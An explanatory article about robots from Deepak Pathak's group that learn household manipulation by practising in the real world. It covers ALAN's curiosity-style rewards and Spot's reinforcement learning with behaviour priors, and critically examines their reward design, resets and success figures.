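# ALAN and later robots from Deepak Pathak's group that learn by practising in the real world

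## What a robot needs before it can practise alone

Deepak Pathak is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who co-founded and runs the robotics company Skild AI. Russell Mendonca completed a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon under Pathak's supervision in 2024. They and various colleagues built robots that get better at household tasks by trying them repeatedly on real objects, with people stepping in as little as possible.

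ALAN, short for Autonomous Learning Agents, was a robot arm that explored two toy kitchens without a set task (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, *ALAN*, 2023). In *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL* (2024), Mendonca, Panov and colleagues had Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, practise moving chairs, standing up a long-handled dustpan and sweeping a paper bag across the floor. *Adaptive Mobile Manipulation for Articulated Objects In the Open World* (2024) describes a wheeled robot, built for about $25,000, that learned to open unfamiliar doors, drawers and refrigerators around the Carnegie Mellon campus. ALAN's arm stayed in one place, while the two 2024 robots were mobile manipulators, which have an arm on a base that can walk or drive.

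Mendonca's thesis, *Exploration for Continually Improving Robots* (2024), describes two usual ways to train robots. Either people steer robots by remote control to collect large sets of demonstrations for the robot to copy, or engineers build simulated worlds for it to train in. Both require people to foresee the homes, objects and tasks the robot will meet, which Mendonca thinks is very hard. A robot that gathers its own experience could keep learning wherever it ends up.

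### Three jobs that people usually do

Take an arm that has to learn to open a cabinet. A camera image goes into the policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action, and out comes a small movement of the gripper. The camera takes another image, the policy produces another movement, and so on for perhaps twenty steps. The record of one such attempt, with its observations, actions and any rewards, is a trajectory. Early on the arm mostly waves about in the air. If the gripper happens to catch the handle and the door swings open, that trajectory earns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the actions in it become more likely. This is reinforcement learning (RL), learning by trial and error. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

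$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count more than late ones. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many attempts.

The formula assumes a good deal of human work. Someone has to choose the goal, such as the cabinet rather than the knife next to it. Someone also has to supply the reward $R$ by judging success, either by watching the robot or by fitting a sensor to the door's hinge. Once the door is open, someone has to shut it before the robot can practise again. This step is called a reset, and it returns the robot and its surroundings to a state from which the next attempt can begin.

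In simulation, judging an attempt and resetting the scene take almost no effort, since the program already has the angle of the door and can set it back to zero. This helps explain why, as Orbik, Sun and colleagues describe in *Fully autonomous real-world reinforcement learning with applications to mobile manipulation* (2023), RL usually happens in a separate, mostly simulated training phase. They add that bringing it to real robots can mean fitting the surroundings with special equipment. Their own robot learned while doing its job, which was to tidy objects off the floors of several rooms. "Fully autonomous" seems a fair description of how it gathered experience, but the researchers had picked the task and arranged for the robot to concentrate on grasping before it learned to navigate.

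So "autonomous" can mean that a robot chooses its own goals, judges its own attempts or puts things back itself, while people still do the other jobs. For example, a robot may reset its own scene for days but still depend on a person's definition of success. Someone may also have to keep picking the pan up off the floor for a robot that needs no assigned task. To understand what "autonomous" means for ALAN, Spot or the door-opener, a reader needs to know who did each job.

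### Putting the scene back without a person

One way to avoid human resets is to train a second policy that undoes the task. For example, while the main policy learns to open a cabinet, the second learns to close it, and the two take turns. Ordinary RL starts each attempt in a state drawn from a fixed distribution. *Leave no Trace* (2017) sets the reset policy the goal of starting from any state and leaving the scene in states that follow that same distribution. If it succeeds, the robot never needs a person to set up the next attempt.

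A robot hand that is learning to turn an object in its palm will keep dropping it, and getting the object back into the palm is at least as hard as turning it. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) “splits the return into several tasks, each with its own policy and reward. The robot had a four-fingered hand on an arm. When it dropped the object, it switched to sliding the object back to the middle of the table, then to lifting it, then to flipping it up into the palm, where it could practise turning again. If the lift failed, it went back to sliding. Failing at one task gave the robot a chance to practise another, and as it improved at each task, it could set up the others more reliably.

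The hand trained for over 60 hours without interruption, but people had first written a reward for every task and drawn up the "task graph", a set of rules for choosing the next task at regular intervals, based on the current state. The method also assumes that success at one task leaves the object where the next task can start. Gupta and colleagues point out that many earlier reset-free methods are special cases of theirs. For example, a do-and-undo pair is a graph with two tasks. The Spot robot's "goal cycles", sets of goals practised in turn, are the same kind of method.

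Neither approach helps when an object lands out of the robot's reach. Mendonca gives the example of objects falling off a table as one reason to put the arm on a mobile base.

MEDAL++, which Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues built at Stanford University and described in *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), was a good system for its time but still needed human help. It too paired a policy that does the task with one that undoes it. For each task, a person first used a game controller to record 50 demonstrations of doing it and 50 of undoing it. The demonstrations were also used to compute the reward. A classifier learned to tell the last few images of the successful demonstrations from the robot's own images, and the policy earned more reward the harder its images were to tell from the successful ones. The undoing policy had a looser target than in *Leave no Trace*. It aimed for the states that the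 demonstrator had passed through on the way to the goal, so the next attempt might begin at the start or partway along.

The arm then practised for 10 to 30 hours per task. During the first 30 minutes, people reset the scene to vary the early data. After that they reset it about once an hour on average, though they sometimes left the robot alone for several hours. They stepped in because the arm sometimes got stuck in one kind of state, even one it could in principle have left, and the training data became too uniform to learn from.

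The robot still needed a reset every hour, so it was not fully autonomous, but resets are usually much more frequent. Sharma and colleagues put the normal interval at 200 to 1,000 steps. The robot took about 3.5 steps a second while training, or some 12,600 an hour, so the normal interval would have meant about 13 to 63 resets an hour. They compared the trained policies with behaviour cloning, a policy that only copied the demonstrations, over 50 trials each. Success at hanging a cloth on a hook rose from 26% to 62%, at covering a bowl with a cloth from 12% to 46%, and at inserting a soft peg from 4% to 52%. The largest gain, from 8% to 82%, was in grasping a cube from positions that the demonstrations had not covered. The figures for both methods are probably slightly high, because they come from the best of several saved versions of the policy.

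### Reward without a task

MEDAL++ still needed people to define the robot's goal through demonstrations. Pathak had been working since graduate school on removing that requirement with an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the robot's own data without a person setting a task.

The version in Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues' *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) pays for surprise. A model predicts what will follow an action, the action happens, and the reward is the size of the error:

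$$r_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|_2^2$$

The term $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a summary of the next state, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ is the model's prediction of that summary, and $\eta$ scales the reward. Because the model trains on everything that happens, familiar actions soon stop earning reward and the policy has to try different ones.

The summary matters because raw images are full of things that nobody can predict. If the error were measured in pixels, an agent could keep earning reward by watching leaves move in a breeze. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the network that produces the summary to work out which action the agent took, given the situation before and after a step. Leaves don't help with that task, so training doesn't push the network to keep them. They tested the method in two video games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no reward except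 prediction error got through a significant part of the first level.

The fix does not cover randomness that the agent causes. If the agent has a remote control for a television that shows random pictures, every press of the button will surprise it. A robot can have the same problem with real objects. An arm nudging a bunch of keys will never predict where each key ends up, so it could keep nudging them all day.

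Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, replaced the error of one model with the disagreement among several. They trained five models of the same world, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the data, and made the reward the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big\|p_k-\bar{p}\big\|^2$$

Here $p_k$ is model $k$'s prediction from the current observation and the action, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the five predictions. Suppose the models predict that a pull will leave the cabinet door open by 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. The variance is 200, so the pull is well worth trying. After many such pulls, the predictions might be 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31 degrees. The variance is then 0.4, so the pull is barely worth repeating.

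The random television stops attracting the robot for a similar reason. With enough data, every model predicts the same average picture. That average is wrong each time, so prediction error stays high, but the models' predictions agree and the reward fades. A small experiment with images of handwritten digits showed this. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Even after long training, prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, whereas disagreement fell to almost nothing for both.

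Switching from prediction error to disagreement had a further advantage for robots. Prediction error contains $\phi(s_{t+1})$, what really happened, so the arm must pull before a computer can score the pull. Disagreement depends only on the present observation, a candidate action and the models' outputs. A computer can therefore plan by scoring thousands of candidate pulls while the arm stands still, then sending the best one to the motors. This saves time on the hardware, which is scarce in robotics. Pathak and colleagues used the same property to calculate directly how to change the action to raise the reward, since the reward is a differentiable function of the action. Prediction error also depends on how the real world responds, which the algorithm can't differentiate, so it has to estimate that change from many noisy attempts.

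The researchers tested the method on a real arm with three objects on a table. After 700 interactions, about 67% of the arm's actions touched objects it had never seen in training, against 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. Nobody had given the arm a goal or scored its attempts, but people replaced the objects by hand after every 100 interactions or whenever the table was empty. Touching objects is a modest skill, and the calculation extended only a short way ahead because predicting long sequences of images was still too hard.

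### World models and LEXA

Looking further ahead takes a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after a sequence of actions. The world models in this line of work compress each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Predicting every pixel at every step would be slow, and the errors would accumulate. Training the model to reconstruct the image from the latent state, using a decoder, encourages the latent state to retain what was in the scene. The model can use each prediction as the starting point for the next, producing an imagined trajectory that takes computing time but no robot time.

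*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) moved the disagreement reward inside such a model. Several small networks each predict the next latent state, and the reward is the variance of their predictions. An exploration policy trains on imagined trajectories to reach places where that variance is high. When the robot goes there, the new data makes the predictions agree more, so the reward falls there and other places become more rewarding.

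A robot that explores well may still be unable to do a task on request. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, combined the two abilities in LEXA, the Latent Explorer Achiever, which has one world model and two policies. The explorer heads for states that the model is uncertain about, with disagreement as its reward. The achiever learns to bring about the state shown in a goal image, practising on images the robot has already seen. Both policies train in imagination, then take equal turns in the environment. What they encounter is added to the data that trains the model and supplies new goals. After training, a person can give the achiever a picture of, say, an open cabinet, and it tries to reproduce that state without further learning.

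Earlier methods tended to pick goals from states the agent had already visited, or to generate images resembling them, which kept the agent close to what it knew. LEXA uses a separate explorer to find sequences of actions whose outcomes its model cannot predict, which is easier than generating an image of a state the agent has never seen. When Mendonca and colleagues removed the explorer, the agent failed to discover the more interesting tasks.

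LEXA also had to judge for itself whether it had reached a goal image. One way was to compare the latent states of the current image and the goal image directly, but the arm fills much of the picture, so a policy could score well by copying the arm's pose and ignoring the objects. The other was to learn how many time steps separate two images. An arm can change its pose in a few steps, so the pose counts for little, while moving a kettle takes longer and counts for more. In a simulated kitchen, LEXA reached 37.5% of the test goals with the time-based measure and 6% with the direct comparison. None of the four earlier methods got above 0.3%. For a simulated walking figure, with no objects to move, the direct comparison did better, at 73% against 37%.

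All of this took place in simulation, across four domains with 40 test goals, and Mendonca and colleagues left real robots to future work. LEXA chose its own practice goals and judged its own attempts, but it didn't have to solve the problem of resets because a simulator can be restarted at any time. The greater obstacle to using it on a real robot was the amount of experience it needed. The LEXA learning curves group the data in bins of 300,000 samples, about as many as MEDAL++ collected in its entire 10 to 30 hours on one task. LEXA did poorly when the group later tried it on ALAN's arm, and Mendonca says ALAN was designed differently because it had to learn from far fewer samples.

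## ALAN: a robot arm that explored two toy kitchens

ALAN's arm gathered about 100 to 150 trajectories in each part of a toy kitchen that it explored. Each trajectory lasted 20 steps, so a run gave at most about 3,000 steps to learn from. One bin on the LEXA learning curves covers a hundred times as many steps. According to Mendonca, 100 trajectories took one to two hours.

Mendonca and colleagues used a seven-joint Franka arm and two play kitchens, each about a metre wide, deep and high. They chose six regions to explore: a knife, a cabinet and a hanging pan in the first kitchen, and a top shelf, a fridge and a pot in the second. The arm explored one region at a time, and each run began with 25 trajectories of random movements. At every step, ALAN received one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels from the camera farther from the gripper, which had the fuller view of the scene. ALAN then moved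 and turned the gripper, and opened or closed it.

### A reward for moving things

A robot has to move objects to learn to handle them, and an object that has moved usually looks different to the camera. Mendonca and colleagues therefore rewarded ALAN for visible change. If they had measured change by subtracting one image from another, ALAN could have earned plenty of reward by moving its arm without touching anything, because the arm moves at almost every step and fills much of the picture.

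*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021), which Pathak co-wrote, had shown the same problem in a small simulated grid with a key and a door. When the researchers rewarded the agent for the size of the change in what it observed, it preferred moving around to picking up the key, because the largest number in the observation marked its own position. They avoided this by counting how often each change and each state had occurred and rewarding the rare ones. This favoured picking up the key, which stayed rare after moving around had become common.

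Mendonca and colleagues removed the arm from the images instead. They trained a segmentation model, which finds the pixels that belong to an object, to recognise the robot in 200 images from the two kitchens. ALAN's software uses this model to mask out the robot, then compares each masked image with the first masked image of the same trajectory:

$$c_t=f\Big(\big\|m(x_t)-m(x_0)\big\|_2,\;\big\|\Psi(m(x_t))-\Psi(m(x_0))\big\|_2\Big)$$

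Here $x_t$ is the image at step $t$, $x_0$ is the first image, and $m$ masks out the robot. The first term compares pixels, and the second compares $\Psi$, visual features from a network already trained to segment other images. The function $f$ blurs the result to remove shadows and reflections, and discards differences below a threshold. This produces the change image $c_t$, which ALAN handles as a grid of 32 by 32 cells. A cell is 1 if that part of the scene has changed and 0 otherwise.

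If the gripper pulls the cabinet door open at step 8, the change image is all zeros before that step. The cells where the door has moved then become 1 and stay 1 while the door is open, so opening it earlier brings more total reward. Mendonca and colleagues also tried comparing each image with the one just before it, but the arm explored better when each image was compared with the first. They think this is because objects move so little in one step that the change is hard to detect.

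The choice of reference also means that nobody has to shut the door to reset the scene after each attempt. If a trajectory starts with the door open, closing it changes the picture about as much as opening a closed door would, so the arm can earn reward from either position.

The measure is crude in other ways. The calculation in Mendonca's thesis skips masked pixels, so it misses whatever the arm is covering. It also favours large objects, since a swinging fridge door changes many more cells than a knife leaving its holder. That probably made little difference here because the arm never had to choose between the fridge and the knife. A robot free to explore a whole kitchen might spend most of its time on doors.

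ALAN had a world model like LEXA's, and Mendonca and colleagues added a part that predicts the change image from the model's latent state. With $\hat c_{t+1}$ as the predicted change image, the reward for a planned step is its size:

$$r^{\text{env}}_t=\big\|\hat c_{t+1}\big\|$$

This is the environment-centric reward, which depends on what happens in the kitchen, no matter how familiar that has become to the robot. Parisi and colleagues, who used the term earlier, compare it to the appeal of a doorbell, which people still want to press after pressing hundreds of them.

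### A reward for uncertainty about what will move

A reward that never wears off has an obvious drawback. If one way of pulling the cabinet door works, it pays as much on the hundredth pull as on the first, and the arm has no reason to try anything else. Mendonca and colleagues therefore added an agent-centric reward, which depends on what the robot's models have yet to learn. It is the disagreement reward from Pathak's earlier work, applied to predictions of the next change image:

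$$r^{\text{agent}}_t=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[p_k(\hat c_{t+1}\mid \hat c_t,a_t)\big]$$

The symbol $p_k$ stands for model $k$'s prediction from the current change image and an action. For example, for one movement of the gripper, three models might predict that a cell of the change image over the knife's handle has a 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 chance of changing. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.06. If all three models predict 0.5 for another movement, the variance is zero, so only the first movement earns an agent-centric reward.

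LEXA's models predicted the whole latent state, including the arm, so LEXA kept collecting data to correct its predictions about the arm. The models behind ALAN's reward predict only change images, which have the arm masked out. Disagreement between their predictions therefore can't come from uncertainty about the arm's position, and the robot earns this reward only by trying actions whose effects on objects are uncertain.

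ALAN's world model still learns to reconstruct the full image, including the arm, and the robot uses that model to plan. The mask only changes which uncertainties the robot pursues.

### Planning a trajectory

ALAN adds the two rewards and looks for a sequence of actions with a high total. In the knife example, both movements have an average predicted change of 0.5 in that cell. With the two rewards weighted equally, the first movement scores 0.56 and the second 0.50, so ALAN tries the first, for which its models' predictions differ.

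The search uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, runs each through the world model and keeps those with the highest predicted reward. It then samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept, and repeats. The arm carries out the resulting plan, the software computes the actual change images, and the new trajectory joins the training data. The models keep training while the arm collects more data.

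Most random sequences of arm movements accomplish nothing, so ALAN uses a separate policy to give the search a starting point. It trains this policy on the past trajectories with the most change, using advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. The policy proposes a sequence by acting in the world model's simulation, and the search begins with variations on that sequence.

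Before each trajectory, the arm also moved its gripper close to the centre of the cabinet handle or the knife. Mendonca and colleagues explain that exploration methods otherwise often spend much of their time in empty space. An object detector trained on existing image collections found the object in the camera image, and a depth camera supplied its position.

In principle, the robot could pick a detected object at random for each trajectory, and later start from random points to find things the detector had missed. Mendonca and colleagues instead chose the object themselves and kept it the same throughout a run to compare methods fairly. They gave LEXA the same starting positions and world model architecture as ALAN. These controls make the comparison more informative, but they leave open whether ALAN could have explored the kitchen without people choosing the object.

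### What happened during exploration

A person counted useful events. For the cabinet, fridge and shelf, this meant opening or closing a door. The knife had to leave its holder, and the pan had to come completely off its hook. For the pot, pushing it or knocking it over was enough. These counts measured how well the robot explored and were not part of its reward.

Besides LEXA, Mendonca and colleagues tested two versions of ALAN that had only the environment-centric reward. One planned through the world model, and the other ran the policy that normally gives the search its starting point. In their plots of cumulative successes, ALAN had the highest total or tied for it in five of the six regions. The exception seems to have been the top shelf, though ALAN succeeded many times there too.

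Both change-only versions did much better than LEXA, which never lifted the knife, so most of the improvement over LEXA seems to come from looking for change outside the robot's body. Looking for change was enough for the shelf. The agent-centric reward helped most with the knife, where the gripper has to be precise and random movements rarely do anything. It also helped with the fridge, where the door moves in the same way as the shelf's but the arm had to work from a more awkward position.

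The experiment shows that adding an uncertainty reward (the agent-centric one) to the change reward helped. It did not test the agent-centric reward alone, so it does not show whether ALAN still needs the change reward. The agent-centric reward might have been enough, since it also directs the arm towards objects.

### Reaching a goal image

Knocking a pot over by accident is some way from being able to do so on request. To test this, a person gave the robot a goal image after exploration had finished, showing a fully open cabinet, fridge or shelf, or a knife in the air. ALAN then searched its own recordings for the trajectory $\tau_i$ with the image most like the goal:

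$$\tau^*=\arg\min_i\;\min_{x_j\in\tau_i}\big\|\phi(x_g)-\phi(x_j)\big\|_2$$

The goal image is $x_g$, and $x_j$ is any image in the trajectory. The function $\phi$ comes from R3M, a network that turns images into features useful for robot control. For a goal image of an open fridge, the search might return the 83rd trajectory because the door was open at its 15th step. ALAN started with the actions from that trajectory and refined them by planning with the world model.

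This method differs from that of LEXA's achiever, which practised on images from its own past. Mendonca and colleagues point out that ALAN could also draw goals from its exploration data, since any state it had seen could serve as one. In the tests, though, people specified all the goals, and ALAN did not practise reaching goals it had set itself.

For each goal, the arm ran the two best-matching trajectories five times each, making ten trials. These are the numbers of successes out of ten:

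| Method | Cabinet | Knife | Fridge | Top shelf |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LEXA | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change only, with planning | 7 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Change only, policy without planning | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| ALAN | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

ALAN succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 21 for the change-only version with planning and 2 for LEXA. Six of ALAN's ten extra successes over the change-only version came from lifting the knife, which no other method managed. This was the clearest benefit of the agent-centric reward.

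The other differences between ALAN and the change-only version are less convincing. The simpler version was ahead by one trial on the top shelf, and ALAN was ahead by two on the fridge, 7 to 5. Mendonca and colleagues omitted the policy without planning from the second kitchen's tests because they considered its results in the first "almost identical" to those with planning. Yet those results included the same 7-to-5 difference on the cabinet. If a two-trial difference is too small to separate those methods, it is also too small to show that ALAN was better at opening the fridge.

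Ten trials is a small sample, and these repeated only two trajectories, so one poor match could account for five failures. The pan and the pot had no goal-reaching test, so the only results for them come from exploration.

### How much people helped

Mendonca and colleagues conclude that ALAN could discover skills and perform useful tasks "without any supervision". This is too strong a claim about the whole experiment, but it fairly describes the reward, since nobody demonstrated how to open the fridge, wrote a reward for it or told the robot during exploration whether an attempt had succeeded.

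People first had to teach the software what the robot looked like. *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics* (2023), a later paper from the same group, describes a similar mask, which marks the robot in an image, and reports that it took about 100 to 200 hand-labelled images. This is a small job that is done once, since the robot looks much the same in another kitchen. The object detector also depended on earlier human labelling, and the researchers had to calibrate the cameras to match places in the image to places the gripper could reach.

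They then decided what the robot would explore. Starting every trajectory beside the knife gives the arm a good deal of guidance, even without an instruction to lift the knife. The reward also contains some human guidance. In the thesis, Mendonca calls rewarding change a "top-down" signal because it relies on the prior belief that touching objects is useful for learning manipulation.

During exploration, people put objects back when the robot could not, for example after the knife or the pan fell, and stepped in when safety required it. Mendonca and colleagues call these resets minimal but do not say how many there were. People may have had to help more often as the arm improved, because a robot that lifts a knife for the first time is likely to drop it. MEDAL++ needed a reset about once an hour, but without a count for ALAN there is no way to tell which robot could work alone for longer.

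A person counted successes and supplied goal images, but this is a smaller objection because those jobs were part of the evaluation, and ALAN could have explored without them. On the project page, Mendonca and colleagues describe the aim as learning with "minimal human supervision", which is a more accurate description of the experiment.

### Where the group went next

ALAN gathered a separate set of data for each object. Mendonca and colleagues suggested next using the exploration data to train a single policy that could reach many different goals. They also suggested having a robot keep learning across tasks with one shared world model, so that what it learned from the cabinet might help it with the fridge.

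Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak made some progress on the shared model in the same year. In *Structured World Models from Human Videos* (2023), they trained a world model on about 50,000 clips of people working in kitchens, then adapted it with a small amount of robot data from several tasks, without task rewards. The clips provided examples of where hands grasp objects and how they move them. Across six tasks and two robots, the method succeeded about twice as often as earlier approaches, with less than 30 minutes of robot interaction.

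*Affordances from Human Videos* used human video to guide exploration directly. A model trained on the videos suggested where to touch an object and which way to move it. The robot then favoured actions like those that had caused the most change. It reached useful states by chance three to ten times as often as a robot exploring at random.

Both projects gave the robot more human knowledge than ALAN had, so it wasted fewer attempts. Both still needed resets. Mendonca says collecting data for the shared world model took 25 to 45 minutes, depending on how long the resets took.

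## A Spot robot that practised with chairs, a dustpan and a broom

Unlike ALAN's arm, Spot can walk over to an object that is out of reach and try again. Mendonca and colleagues put a Spot with an arm in a pen of about 6 by 5 metres with metal railings, and had it practise four tasks for 8 to 15 hours per training run. When its battery ran low, Spot went to a docking station in the pen, recharged and carried on.

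In two of the tasks, Spot had to grasp a chair and move it to a goal position. The pen had a table in the corner for one of these tasks and in the middle for the other, which left less room and made collisions between chair and table much more frequent. In the third task, Spot had to lift the long handle of a dustpan and balance it so that the dustpan stayed upright on its base. In the fourth, it had to sweep a paper bag into a target region with a broom.

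People chose all four of Spot's tasks, so it had a goal from the start and had to get better at reaching it. ALAN, by contrast, had explored by looking for anything it could move.

The policy received images from two cameras on the front of Spot's body and from one fixed above the pen. It also received a goal image and the positions of the body and hand. For the chairs and the broom, each action set how the body should move and turn, and how the hand should move in two directions relative to the body. For the dustpan, the policy controlled only the hand's height and rotation and when the gripper opened.

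### Keeping the practice going

A robot that can walk anywhere in a pen and wave its arm will rarely touch a chair by accident, so every attempt began with a preprogrammed search routine. As Mendonca and colleagues describe it, the software first looked for the object in the fixed camera's image. If it found nothing, it checked Spot's own cameras, moved the robot a random step and looked again.

Once the software had located the chair, an algorithm called RRT* planned a route to it. RRT* tries many short random movements and builds a path from those that avoid obstacles. Grasping software from Boston Dynamics then chose where to grip. The researchers let Spot grip any part of the object, so it could keep practising whichever way the chair had ended up. The grasping software gave Spot more help than ALAN, which had to learn to grasp.

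Once the chair reached its goal, it had to be moved away before Spot could practise again. Mendonca and colleagues handled this with a goal cycle. In the chair tasks, Spot alternated between two goal positions far apart in the pen, so reaching one set up the attempt at the other. The software switched goals when the chair was close enough to its target or after a fixed number of attempts. Without that limit, Spot might have kept failing to reach the same goal.

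Spot used one policy to move a chair and to move it back, rather than a separate policy for each, and a goal image showed where the chair should go. This works well for chairs because both tasks require much the same skill.

Sweeping needed a separate reset, because getting a bag out of the target region takes different skills from sweeping it in. Learning both would have made the problem harder and left less time for sweeping. Mendonca and colleagues therefore used a second Spot to pick up the bag and drop it near its starting position. That robot used the search and grasping routine and did no learning. The dustpan needed no separate reset, because Spot could grasp the handle whether it was lying on the floor or standing up.

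When the researchers ran Spot without the search routine and goal cycles, it made no meaningful progress even over long periods. It was also unsafe, because the arm could get stuck in the railings or hit the wall. They therefore used both measures in all their experiments, including those with competing methods. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how much each measure contributed. Starting with the chair in the gripper might account for most of the benefit.

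### Three ways to use a behaviour prior

Spot would have needed a long time to learn from random movements, even with a chair in its gripper. Mendonca and colleagues gave it a behaviour prior for each task, which is a planner, script or constraint that supplies rough knowledge of how to do it. They combined the priors with the policy in three ways.

For the dustpan, the researchers ran the prior and the policy separately. The prior was a script that turned the hand one way or the other, moved it up and down with some random variation, and finished by lowering it. The researchers first stored many of the script's attempts as training data. The policy then practised by itself, but it could learn from the script's occasional successes as well as its own.

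For the chairs, they ran the two in sequence within each attempt. RRT* began by planning a path towards the goal, and the policy took over for the remaining steps:

$$P(o_0),\ldots,P(o_L),\;\pi(o_{L+1}),\ldots,\pi(o_T)$$

Here $P$ is the prior, $\pi$ is the policy, $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and $L$ is the prior's last step. The planner used the outline of the tabletop but had no information about the chair in Spot's gripper. It could usually bring the chair closer to the goal, but it had no way to free a chair that caught on the table. The policy could learn to do that, and because it started fairly close to the goal, it earned high rewards more often.

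For sweeping, the policy adjusted the prior's action at every step, which researchers call residual control:

$$a_t=P(o_t)+\pi(o_t)$$

The prior kept Spot within half a metre of where the software had last detected the bag. It contained no information about sweeping, so the policy had to learn how to move the broom and respond when the bag slid or changed shape.

In all three cases, Spot learned with an algorithm called RLPD, which can train on a mixture of old and new data. It uses ten networks, called critics, to estimate how much reward will follow an action. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, it trains each critic towards the target

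$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{i\in M}Q_i(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

where $Q_i$ is the estimate from critic $i$ and $M$ is a small random selection of critics. Critics tend to overestimate, and a policy trained on their estimates will favour the actions they overrate. Taking the lowest estimate reduces this problem. If two critics value the next action at 6 and 4, for example, the algorithm uses 4. Mendonca and colleagues used two critics at a time for the chairs and sweeping, and one for the dustpan, where rewards were rare.

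RLPD made four training updates for every step on the robot, which helped it learn from little data. The learning curves cover roughly 3,000 steps for each chair task, a little over 2,000 for sweeping and 800 for the dustpan. Attempts lasted at most 16 steps, or 8 for the dustpan, so 3,000 steps is about 190 full-length attempts at moving a chair. ALAN had a similar number of steps for each object it explored. Over a run of 8 to 15 hours, Spot's 3,000 steps on a chair task work out at one every 10 to 18 seconds. The pace was probably this slow because Spot spent much of its time finding and grasping the chair.

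### From a text prompt to a reward

Spot's reward had to measure progress towards a particular goal, because ALAN's reward for visible change would also have rewarded pushing a chair away from the table. People named the object in a text prompt, and a detection model drew a box around it in the camera image. A second model, Segment Anything, picked out the object's pixels within the box. The software then used depth measurements to locate those pixels in the pen and estimate the object's position.

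The detector's prompts took some trial and error. "Chair" was enough for the chairs, but the prompt for the dustpan was "red broom". The paper bag changed shape as Spot swept it, and the detector put it in different categories, so the prompt for the bag included "box", "envelope", "clipboard" and "street sign". The software also had to ignore objects outside the pen, because the detector often found chairs beyond the railings.

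For the chair tasks, Mendonca gives the position part of the reward as

$$r_{\text{position}}=-x+e^{-x}+e^{-10x}$$

where $x$ is the distance between the chair and its goal. Taking $x$ in metres, the reward is about −1.86 at 2 metres, 0.11 at 0.5 metres and 1.17 at 0.1 metres. The first term encourages Spot to bring the chair closer from anywhere in the pen. The last term is almost zero until the chair is near the goal, then rises steeply. As a result, each centimetre between 0.5 and 0.1 metres is worth about twice as much as each centimetre between 2 and 0.5 metres.

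A second part rewards turning the chair the right way:

$$r_{\text{orientation}}=e^{-w}+e^{-10w}$$

Here $w$ is the difference between the chair's angle and the goal angle. The total reward is the sum of the two parts. An attempt to move a chair counted as a success if its highest reward was above 1, which Mendonca says implies that the chair was "very close to its target".

That would be true if the threshold applied only to position, since $r_{\text{position}}$ reaches 1 at about 13 centimetres. But the thesis defines the reward as the total, and a chair at exactly the right angle earns 2 for orientation alone, so its total would pass 1 while it was still about 1.28 metres from the goal. With the chair turned 30 degrees too far, and $w$ in radians, the limit would be about 34 centimetres. If the researchers applied the threshold as written, some successes may have left the chair well short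 of the goal. The chair also had to pass the threshold at only one step, so it could have moved away afterwards. The same rule applied to every method, so this affects the success rates more than the comparison between methods.

The reward for the dustpan task was simpler because the detector could not find the dustpan while Spot was handling it. Spot lost 0.1 for each step and gained 10 at the end if the handle was high enough after the gripper let go. Standing the dustpan up quickly earned slightly more.

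For sweeping, Spot gained 10 points when the bag was inside the target region. It also gained 10 points for each metre the bag had moved closer since the last step, and lost a small amount for any distance remaining. Spot gained 3 points for progress by moving the bag 30 centimetres closer, but lost almost nothing by moving it 30 centimetres back, because the progress reward could not go below zero. In principle, it could have collected reward by moving the bag back and forth. There is no report that it did, and pushing the bag straight into the region would usually have been easier.

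### What practice achieved

After training, Mendonca and colleagues compared the full method with RL alone, the prior alone and offline RL, which learned only from data that the prior had collected. These are the success rates:

| Task | RL with prior | RL alone | Prior alone | Offline RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chair, table in corner | 100% | 20% | 22% | 10% |
| Chair, table in middle | 80% | 50% | 38% | 20% |
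| Standing up the dustpan | 60% | 20% | 18% | 60% |
| Sweeping | 80% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 80% | 22.5% | 20.8% | 25% |

Mendonca and colleagues claim a three- to fourfold improvement over existing approaches. The averages match that range, with the full method succeeding 3.6 times as often as RL alone, 3.9 times as often as the prior and 3.2 times as often as offline RL. However, these existing approaches were other ways of controlling the same robot, with the same search routine and goal cycles. The experiment therefore shows the value of combining RL with a prior, but not how Spot compares with another group's complete system.

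Sweeping provides the best evidence for combining RL with the prior. Spot wandered around the pen and seldom touched the bag when it used RL alone. With only the prior, it stayed near the bag but lacked the skill to sweep it. Neither method made much progress by itself, while the combination reached 80%.

The full method started each task with a lower success rate than the prior and about the same rate as RL alone, then overtook both with practice. In the chair tasks, the planner kept making the same mistake when the chair hit the table, whereas the trained policy learned to recover.

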